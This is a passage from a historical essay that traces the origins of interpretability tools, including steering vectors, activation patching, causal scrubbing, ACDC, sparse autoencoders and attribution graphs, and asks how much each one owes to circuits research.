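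Anders Larsen and colleagues computed similar vectors from labeled photographs in the same year. In 2016, Tom White described a "smile vector" as the average for images with a smile minus the average for images without one, a description that would fit most steering today. He also ran into a problem that people who steer language models still have. The women in his photographs smiled more often than the men, so his vector made faces more feminine as well as happier. He fixed this by balancing the groups before he averaged them.

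In 2017 Gabriel Goh, who later co-wrote the first Circuits post, used a technique for finding sparse combinations to extract meaningful directions automatically. One of them changed a generated sentence from describing one airplane to describing several. Two years later Ali Jahanian, Lucy Chai and Phillip Isola studied what they called the "steerability" of image generators. They moved images along directions for zoom, position and brightness, and found that how far they could go depended on how varied the training photographs were.

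Meanwhile, language researchers had started to edit their models' hidden states. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a history of causal methods in interpretability, dates the first hints of the current wave to 2017 and 2018. One of its examples is a 2018 paper by Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, who studied how a recurrent language model, an older design than the transformer, keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural. They trained a probe to read this from the hidden state. When the probe got it wrong, they adjusted the state along the probe's gradient, and the model then became better at choosing the right verb form.

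With a linear probe, this adjustment is already a steering vector. Let $w$ be the probe's weights, $p$ the probability it gives to "plural", and $y$ the correct answer, 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The gradient of the probe's error with respect to the state $h$ is $(p - y)w$, so a step that reduces the error is

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w,$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. The direction is always $w$ or its opposite, and the more wrong the probe is, the bigger the step.

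In December 2019, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues published the Plug and Play Language Model. They wanted to control a model's topic and tone without retraining it. They attached a small classifier for each topic or sentiment to a frozen GPT-2. Before the model chose each new token, they used the classifier's gradient to adjust the stored activations that the model's attention heads read. Given the prompt "My dog died", the steered model wrote a fond tribute to a dog who had been a legend in his home state of Virginia. Turner and colleagues call this work an early antecedent of their own.

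### A vector for every sentence

The term "steering vector" in ActAdd comes from Subramani, Suresh and Peters's *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). They too wanted to control the text a model generates, which others had tried to do by training new decoders, searching for good prompts or fine-tuning the model. Subramani's group suspected that a frozen model already contained the information it needed to write any given sentence, and that the right vector would make the model write it.

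They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. For each sentence $x$ they started from a random vector $z$, added it to the model's activations, and improved it by gradient descent to make the sentence as likely as possible:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, z).$$

They then gave the model only a starting marker and the finished vector, and checked whether it wrote the sentence. They did this for 256 sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia, and scored the output with BLEU, a measure of word overlap on which 100 is an exact match. The average score was 99.8 when they added the vector in layer 6 at the first token only, 34.0 when they added it to the embeddings, and 6.7 when they added it just before the output matrix. The vectors were worse at recovering sentences with shuffled words, and worse still at recovering random tokens,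 so they must have relied on what the model had learned about English rather than simply storing the text.

Subramani and colleagues then computed such a vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp reviews, averaged each group and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. Adding 1.5 times the difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" made the model write that the desserts were very tasty. Changing positive sentences to negative worked less well. Subtracting 1.5 times the difference from the vector for "the taste is excellent!" produced repetitive text about bitter taste, and it took twice the difference to get "the taste is unpleasant." The method did about as well as several models built for changing sentiment, and much worse than models that used techniques from machine translation.

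Subramani and colleagues discuss related work on sentence autoencoders, adapters, Dathathri's model and other ways of controlling text, along with Subramani's 2019 attempt to recover sentences from recurrent language models. They discuss no research on circuits there. To explain why steering failed at the embedding layer, they cite studies of what the layers of language models such as BERT encode, the literature that produced probes. They add the vector to what they call hidden states, and they did not need Elhage's description of the residual stream to do it. The output of an attention layer goes straight into the stream, so adding a vector to that output has the same effect as adding it to the stream.

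### The cheese vector

Alex Turner got the idea for ActAdd from shard theory, a theory about the goals of AI systems that he and other alignment researchers developed. According to the theory, a trained agent has many narrow drives rather than a single overarching goal, and the situation determines which drives are active. If that is right, a network's current goal should be part of its activations, which change with the situation, and a researcher could change the goal by editing those activations.

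In early 2023 he led a team that tried this on a network trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese had always been near the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the corner anyway. The team wrote down their predictions before running experiments, to guard against hindsight bias.

Turner describes the "cheese vector" as the difference between the network's activations on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it. When the team subtracted this vector at every step, the mouse ignored the cheese. He also found a "top-right vector" that drew the mouse to that corner, and both vectors could be used at once. However, adding the cheese vector or subtracting the top-right vector did little. Turner conjectured that such simple edits could deeply change what a model values without retraining. The team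 tried the same thing on GPT-2 and posted the results in May 2023, followed by a paper in August.

It is debatable whether this work belongs to the reverse-engineering program. The team said they had set out to do mechanistic interpretability on the maze network, and they did look for the components that track the cheese, but they credit the cheese vector with leading them to those components. The vector worked best at one layer, so they searched that layer and found channels that tracked the cheese's location. By setting a single number in one channel, they could often send the mouse where they chose. Turner also thought that people should be able to choose which goal a network pursues without fully understanding its circuitry.

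### What "Love" minus "Hate" can do

Turner and colleagues measured ActAdd on standard tests by applying the love-hate vector to OPT and LLaMA-3, two open models from Meta. LLaMA-3 dates from 2024, so these results come from a later revision of the paper. In the first test, the models continued prompts that tend to bring out offensive text, and an automatic scorer rated the toxicity. In the second, they continued film reviews, with the aim of switching the sentiment. The last column gives the perplexity of the new text according to a version of GPT-3, where higher values usually mean clumsier writing.

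| Test | Model | Unsteered | Steered | Perplexity, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9 → 13.8 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | LLaMA-3 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3 → 6.7 |
| Negative review to positive | OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 → 21.0 |
| Negative review to positive | LLaMA-3 | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 → 15.2 |
| Positive review to negative | OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 → 24.2 |
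| Positive review to negative | LLaMA-3 | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 → 8.6 |

These effects are real but modest for toxicity, and the text often gets worse. A rival method that adjusts the model's next-token probabilities switched 63.1% of positive reviews on OPT, but its perplexity was 68.4. ActAdd's advantage is mostly convenience, since it takes two prompts and a few minutes of trial and error. The wedding vector also barely changed the model's answers to general-knowledge questions.

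Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues made this method more robust in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They average the difference over many pairs of examples, such as factual and made-up answers, and add the result at every token after the user's prompt. Averaging cancels out whatever is peculiar to one pair, as it did when White averaged over large sets of faces. Turner is a co-author, so this was a continuation of the earlier work. Others have since steered with features from sparse autoencoders, which do come from the program.

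### Truthfulness, honesty and a model from neuroscience

In June 2023, less than a month after the GPT-2 post, Kenneth Li, who had led the Othello work, and colleagues published a method called inference-time intervention. They wanted to close the gap between the information a language model seems to represent internally and the answers it gives. They trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones, picked the heads whose probes were most accurate, and shifted those heads' outputs in the "true" direction at every token. On a test of questions that people often get wrong, this raised the share of the Alpaca model's answers that were both truthful and informative from 32.5% to 65.1%.

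Turner and colleagues describe this method as similar to theirs and independently developed. They note that it needs dozens of labeled examples, compared with two for ActAdd, and that it was designed for truthfulness, while they tried a range of topics and moods. The method intervenes on individual attention heads, which circuits researchers study, but Li's group chose the heads using only probes and did not have to find out what any head computes.

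Andy Zou and colleagues published *Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency* in October 2023. They modeled their approach on cognitive neuroscience, where David Barack and John Krakauer had distinguished two ways to explain the mind. One traces the connections between neurons, and the other looks at patterns of activity across populations of cells. Zou's group compared mechanistic interpretability, with its search for circuits, to the first and chose the second. They also borrowed the experimental routine of brain imaging. They presented the model with contrasting stimuli, such as instructions to be honest or dishonest, recorded the activations, and looked for the direction that best separated the conditions. They then used that direction to monitor and steer the model.

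This is the clearest statement of intent by any of the inventors. But the paper came five months after ActAdd, so it cannot show that steering would have started without the program. The program also influenced the paper, if only by giving Zou's group an approach to contrast with their own.

### Vectors that come from attention heads

Some inventors were trying to find mechanisms. In October 2023 Eric Todd and colleagues in David Bau's group studied how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a good model answers "slow". To find the heads that carry the task, Todd's group used causal mediation analysis, which Mueller and colleagues (Todd and Bau among them) explain as a comparison of two runs:

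$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2)).$$

Here $z$ is the component under study, $z_1$ is its natural value, $z_2$ is the value the researcher forces on it, and $m$ measures the output. Todd's group scrambled the examples in the prompt so that they no longer defined a task, then replaced one head's output with its average on intact prompts. If the probability of "slow" rises from 5% to 30%, the head is responsible for 25 points. (The sign depends on which run comes first.)

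About ten heads accounted for most of the effect in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The sum of their average outputs is a "function vector". When the team added the function vector for antonyms to the activations on an unrelated prompt, the model began to give antonyms. In the same month, Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson published a simpler method with a similar result. Without identifying the heads, they took the activation at the end of a prompt with examples and substituted it for the corresponding activation in a prompt without examples. The model then performed the task.

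In related work that spring, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick had traced how a model answers questions about capital cities. They found that the ordinary neurons of one layer add a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same vector in an unrelated context, "China" became "Beijing".

Todd's and Merullo's vectors are by-products of research into how models compute things, so they belong to the program as defined here. But mediation analysis did not come from the Circuits thread. Mueller and colleagues trace it to the philosopher David Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and credit Jesse Vig and colleagues with bringing it to language models in 2020.

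### Who could have learned from whom

| Method | First public | Source of the vector | Link to circuits research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug and Play | December 2019 | Classifier's gradient, recomputed for each token | None, because the program had not started |
| Subramani and colleagues | May 2022 | Gradient descent, one vector per sentence | None in their related work |
| ActAdd | May 2023 | Difference between two prompts | Residual stream, features as directions, software |
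| Inference-time intervention | June 2023 | Probes and labeled answers | Works on single attention heads; a co-author had worked with Elhage |
| Representation engineering | October 2023 | Many contrasting inputs | Defined in opposition to it |
| Function vectors | October 2023 | Heads found by intervention | Shares its aim |

The first two rows are the best evidence of independence. Dathathri's group could not have learned from a program that did not exist yet. Subramani's group could have, but everything they did follows from the work they cite, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the mechanistic community at the time as working mostly apart from other language researchers.

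The methods from 2023 are harder to separate. A month is too short for Li's group to have copied ActAdd, run the experiments and written a paper. But both groups had connections to the program. Chris Olah and Neel Nanda commented on a draft by Turner and colleagues, who used TransformerLens, a library Nanda had built for mechanistic interpretability. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had co-written a 2022 paper with Elhage about how networks fit more features into their activations than the activations have dimensions. And in March 2023 Nanda had steered Li's Othello model by adding a linear probe's direction to its activations.

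So these two inventions may share an influence. But Wattenberg had already helped develop TCAV in 2018, which turns a probe's weights into a direction for a concept. Even without that influence, the TCAV paper and the probing literature would probably have been enough to lead Li's group to their method.

Much of the method already existed by the end of 2022. White had subtracted averages of latent vectors in 2016. Subramani's group had shown that a language model still generates sensible text when a vector is added to its middle layers. They had also subtracted averages, but of vectors they had to find by optimization. Haghighatkhah's group had computed the difference between class averages in order to delete it. The remaining step was to skip the optimization and add the difference between raw activations. Turner and colleagues seem to have been the first to do this in a language model,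 and it was useful because it cut the work to minutes. But it was a small step, and several people were close to it. In April 2023, Evan Hernandez, Belinda Li and Jacob Andreas published a way to change the text GPT-J generates about a person or thing by adding a learned vector at a single token. Without Turner's team, the field would probably have had a method like ActAdd within the year.

The program contributed an explanation of why steering works. Turner and colleagues write that they follow Elhage's 2022 paper in hypothesizing that networks represent features as directions, and they cite Nanda's Othello result in support. If "love" is a direction, adding that direction to a network's activations should produce more love. But they say they were surprised that activations from separate runs could combine, since nobody had trained the model to allow it. Their surprise suggests that they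 did not derive the method from the hypothesis.

### Why inventors are imperfect witnesses

The same team gave two accounts of why ActAdd matters. The May 2023 post mainly hoped for a way to change an AI's goals with few resources, and a fund that supports work on AI risk had paid for the project. The abstract of the later paper says the aim is to bring out capabilities that prompting does not, and its evidence is performance on sentiment and toxicity. Both accounts may be true, since authors present the motive their readers will care about, and reviewers at a machine-learning conference care about benchmarks.

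The influences a paper lists may also have little to do with how the idea arose. According to the statement of contributions in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner did the conceptual work and Gavin Leech did the literature review. The review therefore shows which earlier papers resemble ActAdd, but not which ones Turner had in mind when he thought of it. The post presented linear features mainly as a conclusion that the experiments supported, whereas the paper presented them as a hypothesis from Elhage.

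Omissions are harder to detect. Subramani's group might have read the Circuits thread and seen no reason to mention it, and critics have accused Zou's group of passing over earlier work. The best check is to look at what people were doing before they had a method to explain. Subramani had been looking for vectors that reproduce sentences since 2019, in recurrent networks. Wattenberg had been working with concept directions since 2018. Turner was trying to change the goals of a mouse in a maze two months before he tried to change the mood of GPT-2's text. The May 2023 post included the maze results, so he did not add the interest in goals later to make ActAdd sound important.

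## Tools built in order to study circuits

The evidence suggests that the field would have had probes, steering, erasure and the logit lens without the reverse-engineering program. To check that the method doesn't lead to the same conclusion for every invention, we can apply it to tools that researchers built to find circuits.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are a finding, not a tool, but researchers tried out several of the later tools on them. Elhage and colleagues came across them in 2021 by measuring which attention heads work together. For a head in the first layer and a head in the second, they took the matrix for what the first head writes, $W_{OV}$, and the matrix for what the second attends to, $W_{QK}$, and calculated

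$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the second head ignores everything the first one writes. They subtracted the score that random matrices would give, and most pairs then had nothing left. The exceptions were a few second-layer heads that all depended on the same first-layer head, which mostly attended to the previous token.

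That first-layer head adds information about the previous token to each token's stream, so an induction head in the second layer can find the token that followed an earlier "A". Elhage's team tested this on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English doesn't help, and found that the heads still attended to the right places.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. They measured it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and deleted individual heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads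 formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too.

In small attention-only models, deleting the induction heads removed much of the in-context learning, which is causal evidence that the heads contribute to it. Olsson's team acknowledged that the evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

Before 2021, language researchers had described many individual heads with predictable behavior. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the work on induction heads with going further and interpreting how pairs of heads interact. The composition score makes sense only to someone who has already decided to explain a network as interacting components, so this route to the discovery depended on the circuits program. Someone might have found induction heads another way, since nostalgebraist was already puzzled in 2020 by how GPT-2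 copied "plasma", and the odd attention pattern is easy to see in a picture. The explanation would probably have taken longer. Theorists have since studied induction heads, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts slow their formation.

### Activation patching

Circuit researchers adopted the technique they rely on most from earlier work. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used it to find which parts of a language model carry gender stereotypes. In one example, after "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. To test a single neuron or attention head, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the text, set that component to the value it had taken for "man", and let the model finish.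 The resulting change in the ratio is the component's indirect effect. A small number of components accounted for much of the total.

Causal mediation analysis, as Vig's team used it, is activation patching under another name. They adapted it from causal inference, where Judea Pearl had considered a drug that gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. The neuron corresponds to the aspirin. Vig's team wanted to go beyond probes, which find only correlations. Their paper appeared in April 2020, a month after the first Circuits post, and its related work section covers probes, saliency methods and earlier edits to hidden states, but not the Circuits thread.

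In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, from the same month, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used interventions for a purpose much closer to reverse-engineering. They wrote a two-step algorithm for deciding whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. The algorithm compares the two words and then reverses the answer if the sentence contains "not". Dancing implies moving, for example, but not moving implies not dancing. They found that BERT computes the word comparison and uses it on large subsets of their examples.

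Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first use of activation patching on neural networks to these two papers, correcting Nanda, who had credited a 2022 paper on editing facts. The two are not fully independent, because Geiger's group cites Vig's. Geiger's paper arguably belongs to the reverse-engineering program as defined here, because it aimed to find out whether a network runs a particular algorithm. But its algorithm came from work on logic in language, and its methods from probing and from Vig. So some language researchers wanted algorithmic explanations without prompting from Olah's group.

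Elhage's team also replaced activations. To find out whether long chains of heads mattered in their two-layer model, they ran the model repeatedly with its attention patterns held fixed, replacing each head's output with the one saved from the previous run. This let them delete chains of a given length without deleting the heads themselves. Researchers would have swapped activations between runs even without the program, but those in the program did it systematically, with the aim of tracing a whole computation.

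### Path patching and the indirect object

Activation patching can't separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads. If head A affects the output both directly and through head B, replacing A's activation changes both effects. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, solved this with path patching. They ran the model on one sentence and replaced A's output with its output on another sentence, but only in the input to a chosen receiver. They kept other heads at their original values up to the receiver and ran the later layers as usual.

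"Interpretability in the Wild" aims to explain how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. On sentences like this, the model gives the indirect object a higher score than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56 logits.

The replacement sentences kept the grammar but used three unrelated names, which removed the information the model needed. The researchers then worked backwards from the output. The first search found "name mover" heads, which attend to "Mary" and copy it. A second search, for heads that affect where the name movers attend, found four "S-inhibition" heads, which reduce the name movers' attention to "John", the subject. The S-inhibition heads depend on heads that detect that "John" has appeared twice, including induction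 heads, in a role that Elhage's team had not anticipated. In effect, the model identifies the names, rules out the repeated one and outputs the one that remains.

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To test it, Wang's team replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations and measured the score gap again. The gap was 0.46 smaller than the full model's, so the circuit recovered 87% of the behavior.

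That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because a smaller circuit that left out two of the seven classes fell short by only 0.1. When the team deleted the name movers from the model, the score gap fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads that normally do something else took over the copying. So they added a test in which they deleted the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked that this affected both equally. The circuit did well when they chose the deletions at random or by class, but when they searched for the worst set of heads to delete, the difference between the circuit and the full model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original score gap.

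Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating the right name, "Mary", should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model rank the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, whereas repeating "John" had no such effect. They admitted that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

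Wang's team describes path patching as a generalization of Vig's method. Vig wanted to know how much each component matters, and the original method is enough for that. Separating one path from another is necessary only for mapping the connections between components. The sentence task has also become a standard test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used it, partly because the findings could be compared with the known circuit.

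### Causal scrubbing

Wang's team had to invent its own tests, as had most people who published a circuit. In 2022, some of their colleagues at Redwood Research, the nonprofit AI safety lab where most of the team worked, proposed a general test in *Causal Scrubbing*. These colleagues say the indirect-object study strongly inspired them.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a model answers "true" whenever either of its first two inputs exceeds 3, and that component A checks the first input. Because 5 and 8 both exceed 3, A should behave the same on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), and replacing its activation on one with its activation on the other should make no difference. If the hypothesis also implies that some component is irrelevant, that component's activation can come from any input. The procedure makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run, and measures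 how much of the model's performance remains.

Redwood's researchers tried causal scrubbing on induction heads in a two-layer model. Their simplest hypothesis, that the later head finds earlier copies of the current token and copies the token that followed, recovered only 35% of the performance. They reached 86% by revising the hypothesis to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, include more paths from the first layer, and give special treatment to three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. On a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, their most detailed hypothesis recovered 72%.

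Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the causal scrubbing work, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led his group to give up the subject a few months later. He thinks few people adopted causal scrubbing because it is a nuisance to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he thinks they deserve. Others in the same discussion pointed out that it had confirmed explanations of some very small models.

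Researchers at Stanford separately developed a similar idea, causal abstraction. According to the Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, Geiger's 2020 paper used an early version of it, and he and others worked out the theory in 2021 and 2022. Like Redwood's method, causal abstraction involves matching parts of a network to the variables of a simpler algorithm and swapping activations between inputs. Its swaps are mostly ones that should change the answer in a predictable way, whereas Redwood's should change nothing. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) later gave a common account of both methods. Without Redwood's work, the field would still have had a formal test of circuit hypotheses, though perhaps not one that gives a single score for a whole explanation.

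### Automated circuit discovery

Finding a circuit by hand is slow. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated part of the work with an algorithm called ACDC. Conmy had also worked on the indirect-object study.

A person still has to choose the behavior, write prompts that show it and prompts that don't, and decide whether the parts of the circuit will be heads, neurons or something else. ACDC then treats the model as a graph, with the parts as nodes and the connections between them as edges. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each edge, it replaces the information flowing along the edge with information from a prompt that does not show the behavior, and keeps the edge only if

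$$D\big(G \,\Vert\, H_{\text{new}}\big) - D\big(G \,\Vert\, H\big) \ge \tau .$$

Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains so far, $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without the edge, and $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predictions is from another. With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.05, an edge is removed if removing it adds 0.02 to the divergence and kept if removing it adds 0.4. The threshold applies to one edge at a time, so ten edges whose removals each add 0.04 would all be removed, although together the removals add 0.4.

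One test of ACDC used sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. Michael Hanna and colleagues had already worked out the circuit by hand. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. The manual study had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in the circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, describes such results as coming "without human intervention", which is too generous given how much a person has to set up. Conmy's team found the method fragile. It did badly on two tiny models with known algorithms until the team replaced activations with zeros instead of activations from other prompts.

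Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods. In 2019, Paul Michel and colleagues ranked attention heads by importance to prune the less useful ones. In 2021, Steven Cao, Victor Sanh and Alexander Rush trained a mask that kept only the parts of a model that a linear probe needed to recover a linguistic property. Conmy and colleagues adapted both methods to use activations from other prompts as replacements, and removed the probe from the second. ACDC did better on three of the five circuits, but they describe its overall performance as competitive with the mask method.

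People who pruned networks or studied probes were therefore close to having a tool that picks out small subnetworks. But they were not trying to recover circuits, and nobody could have checked whether the tool's output was right without circuits already worked out by hand to compare it against.

### Sparse autoencoders

Circuits are harder to understand when their neurons respond to unrelated things. In 2020, Olah's group described such a neuron in an image network, which responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In 2022, Elhage and others proposed an explanation, the superposition hypothesis. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. In one of their toy networks, five features shared two dimensions, with their directions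 pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

If the hypothesis is right, a researcher should look for those directions instead of interpreting neurons. A sparse autoencoder does this with two small computations:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The first turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second rebuilds the activation by adding up the columns of $W_d$, one direction per feature, in proportion to those strengths. Training minimizes

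$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activation accurately while keeping the total strength low. (Researchers usually fix each direction's length at 1, since otherwise the network could dodge the penalty with tiny strengths and very long directions.)

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two together rebuild it exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, and the third rebuilds it alone with a strength of 5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favors the single feature. A strength of 4.95 does slightly better than 5, because it lowers the penalty by 0.005 and raises the error by only 0.0025. Making features look weaker than they are is a known flaw of the penalty.

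The objective is much older than the hypothesis. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles and positions. They searched for directions that could rebuild patches of natural photographs using only a few directions per patch, and the directions they found looked like the cells' preferred patterns. They had no encoder, so they solved a small optimization problem for each patch. Machine-learning researchers later added encoders, and in 2013 Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey published a version that keeps only the few strongest features.

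Language researchers also took up the idea. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed in 2016 that the vector for a word like "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its meanings, such as the garment and the drawn match, and used sparse coding to separate them. Saphra and Wiegreffe list several other examples, including a 2018 paper in which Anant Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors. In March 2021, 18 months before the superposition paper, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen (one of the inventors of sparse coding) and Yann LeCun applied the method to the activations of BERT.

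The program did not invent the method, and Yun's paper had already used it on a transformer, though the paper seems to have drawn few followers at the time. Researchers in the program returned to the idea because they needed better parts for their circuits. Elhage's 2022 paper suggested looking for more directions than there are dimensions. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that a sparse autoencoder could recover the known features of artificial data.

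Two teams then showed that sparse autoencoders worked on language models. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and colleagues used them on small Pythia models and found that the resulting features let the team locate the causes of the indirect-object behavior more precisely than earlier ways of dividing up the activations. In October, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the Anthropic results inspired a flurry of follow-up work, citing about ten papers.

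The program therefore changed how widely sparse autoencoders were used and what they were used for. It may also have led to their development sooner, though only slightly sooner if Olshausen's group would have continued its work anyway. The training objective doesn't refer to circuits, and Mueller and colleagues point out that the method is correlational. It finds patterns in activations, but researchers need a separate intervention to show that the model uses them.

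### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Even with good features, circuits are hard to trace through MLP layers. The neurons there are nonlinear, so how much a feature entering a layer affects a feature leaving it depends on everything else entering. Researchers can patch one feature at a time and see the effect on a given input, but they cannot read a general rule from the weights.

In 2024, Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda dealt with this using transcoders. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder and nearly the same objective. The difference is that it receives the input of a block and learns to predict the block's output, so it can stand in for the block. If feature $i$ in one layer has strength $z_i(x)$ on input $x$ and writes along the direction $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer reads along $e_j$, then the direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is

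$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

The second factor depends only on weights, so it is the same for every text. If it is 0.5 and feature $i$ has a strength of 3, feature $i$ adds 1.5 to feature $j$. Dunefsky's team used this to revisit the circuit that Hanna's group found for dates.

In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method. They trained transcoders whose features can write to every later layer and used them to replace all the ordinary neurons in a model. The replacement model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. To study a single prompt, they therefore kept the attention patterns from the original run, as Elhage's team had done in 2021, and added back the transcoders' errors. With those fixed, each feature's effect on every later feature is a simple multiplication. They drew these effects as an attribution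 graph, a diagram of which features influenced which on the way to an output, and removed the parts that hardly mattered.

The team studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, handled a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, Dallas led to Texas, which combined with features about capitals to produce Austin. When the team swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The team said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method held attention patterns fixed, the graphs could not show why a head attended where it did, a limitation Anthropic researchers began to address that July.

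A transcoder is useful mainly for following a computation through a block. Someone who wants to label or steer features can use a sparse autoencoder and has little reason to prefer a transcoder. An attribution graph is a circuit diagram, so people build one only when they want a circuit. By contrast, Anthropic's J-lens of 2026 does not depend on circuits.

### How much of each design presupposes circuits

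The table puts the tools in order, starting with the one whose design would make least sense to someone with no interest in circuits.

| Tool | What the design takes from circuits research | Closest relative outside the program |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs | The output is a circuit, and the method needs transcoders and fixed attention patterns | None close |
| Transcoders | The reason for predicting a block's output from its input | Sparse coding |
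| Path patching | The need to separate one connection from another | Vig's mediation analysis |
| ACDC | The graph, and hand-drawn circuits to check the results | Pruning, trained masks |
| Causal scrubbing | A hypothesis about which parts compute what | Causal abstraction |
| Sparse autoencoders | A reason to expect overlapping features, but no part of the objective | Olshausen and Field; Yun and colleagues |
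| Activation patching | Nothing | Vig's method is the same technique |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. Causal scrubbing presupposes a circuit as much as ACDC does, but it has a closer alternative, since Geiger's group had published a formal theory by 2021. The top and bottom rows are much clearer, so the method does distinguish between inventions. By the same standard, all four simple tools would belong in the bottom row with activation patching.

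Tools near the top depend on somebody wanting to recover a network's algorithm, and researchers had that goal before the Circuits thread existed. Mueller and colleagues describe the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation, the standard way to train networks, as arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study, because David Rumelhart and his co-authors inspected every weight and activation of a small network to see what rule it had learned. Other researchers spent the 1990s extracting rules from networks, until the networks grew too large for this.

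Geiger's group was already testing algorithms in BERT in 2020, so somebody would probably have looked for circuits in transformers anyway, and a version of path patching or ACDC could have followed a few years late. Attribution graphs seem less likely to have appeared, because they needed a way to split a transformer into separate paths, a method for finding features, and a company willing to train very large transcoders on its own commercial model to see how the model reaches an answer.

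## Experiments that compare simple tools with circuit-derived ones

The sparse autoencoder is the easiest of the program's tools to compare with the simple ones, because a feature's strength can be used as a probe's reading and its direction as a steering vector. If the features are the concepts a network uses, they should work better than directions fitted to a few labeled examples. The program would then have improved probing and steering, two methods it did not invent.

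Several groups have tested this since early 2025, though their results have no bearing on where the tools came from.

### Detecting harmful prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected sparse autoencoders to help with unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few interpretable features should have less opportunity to do that.

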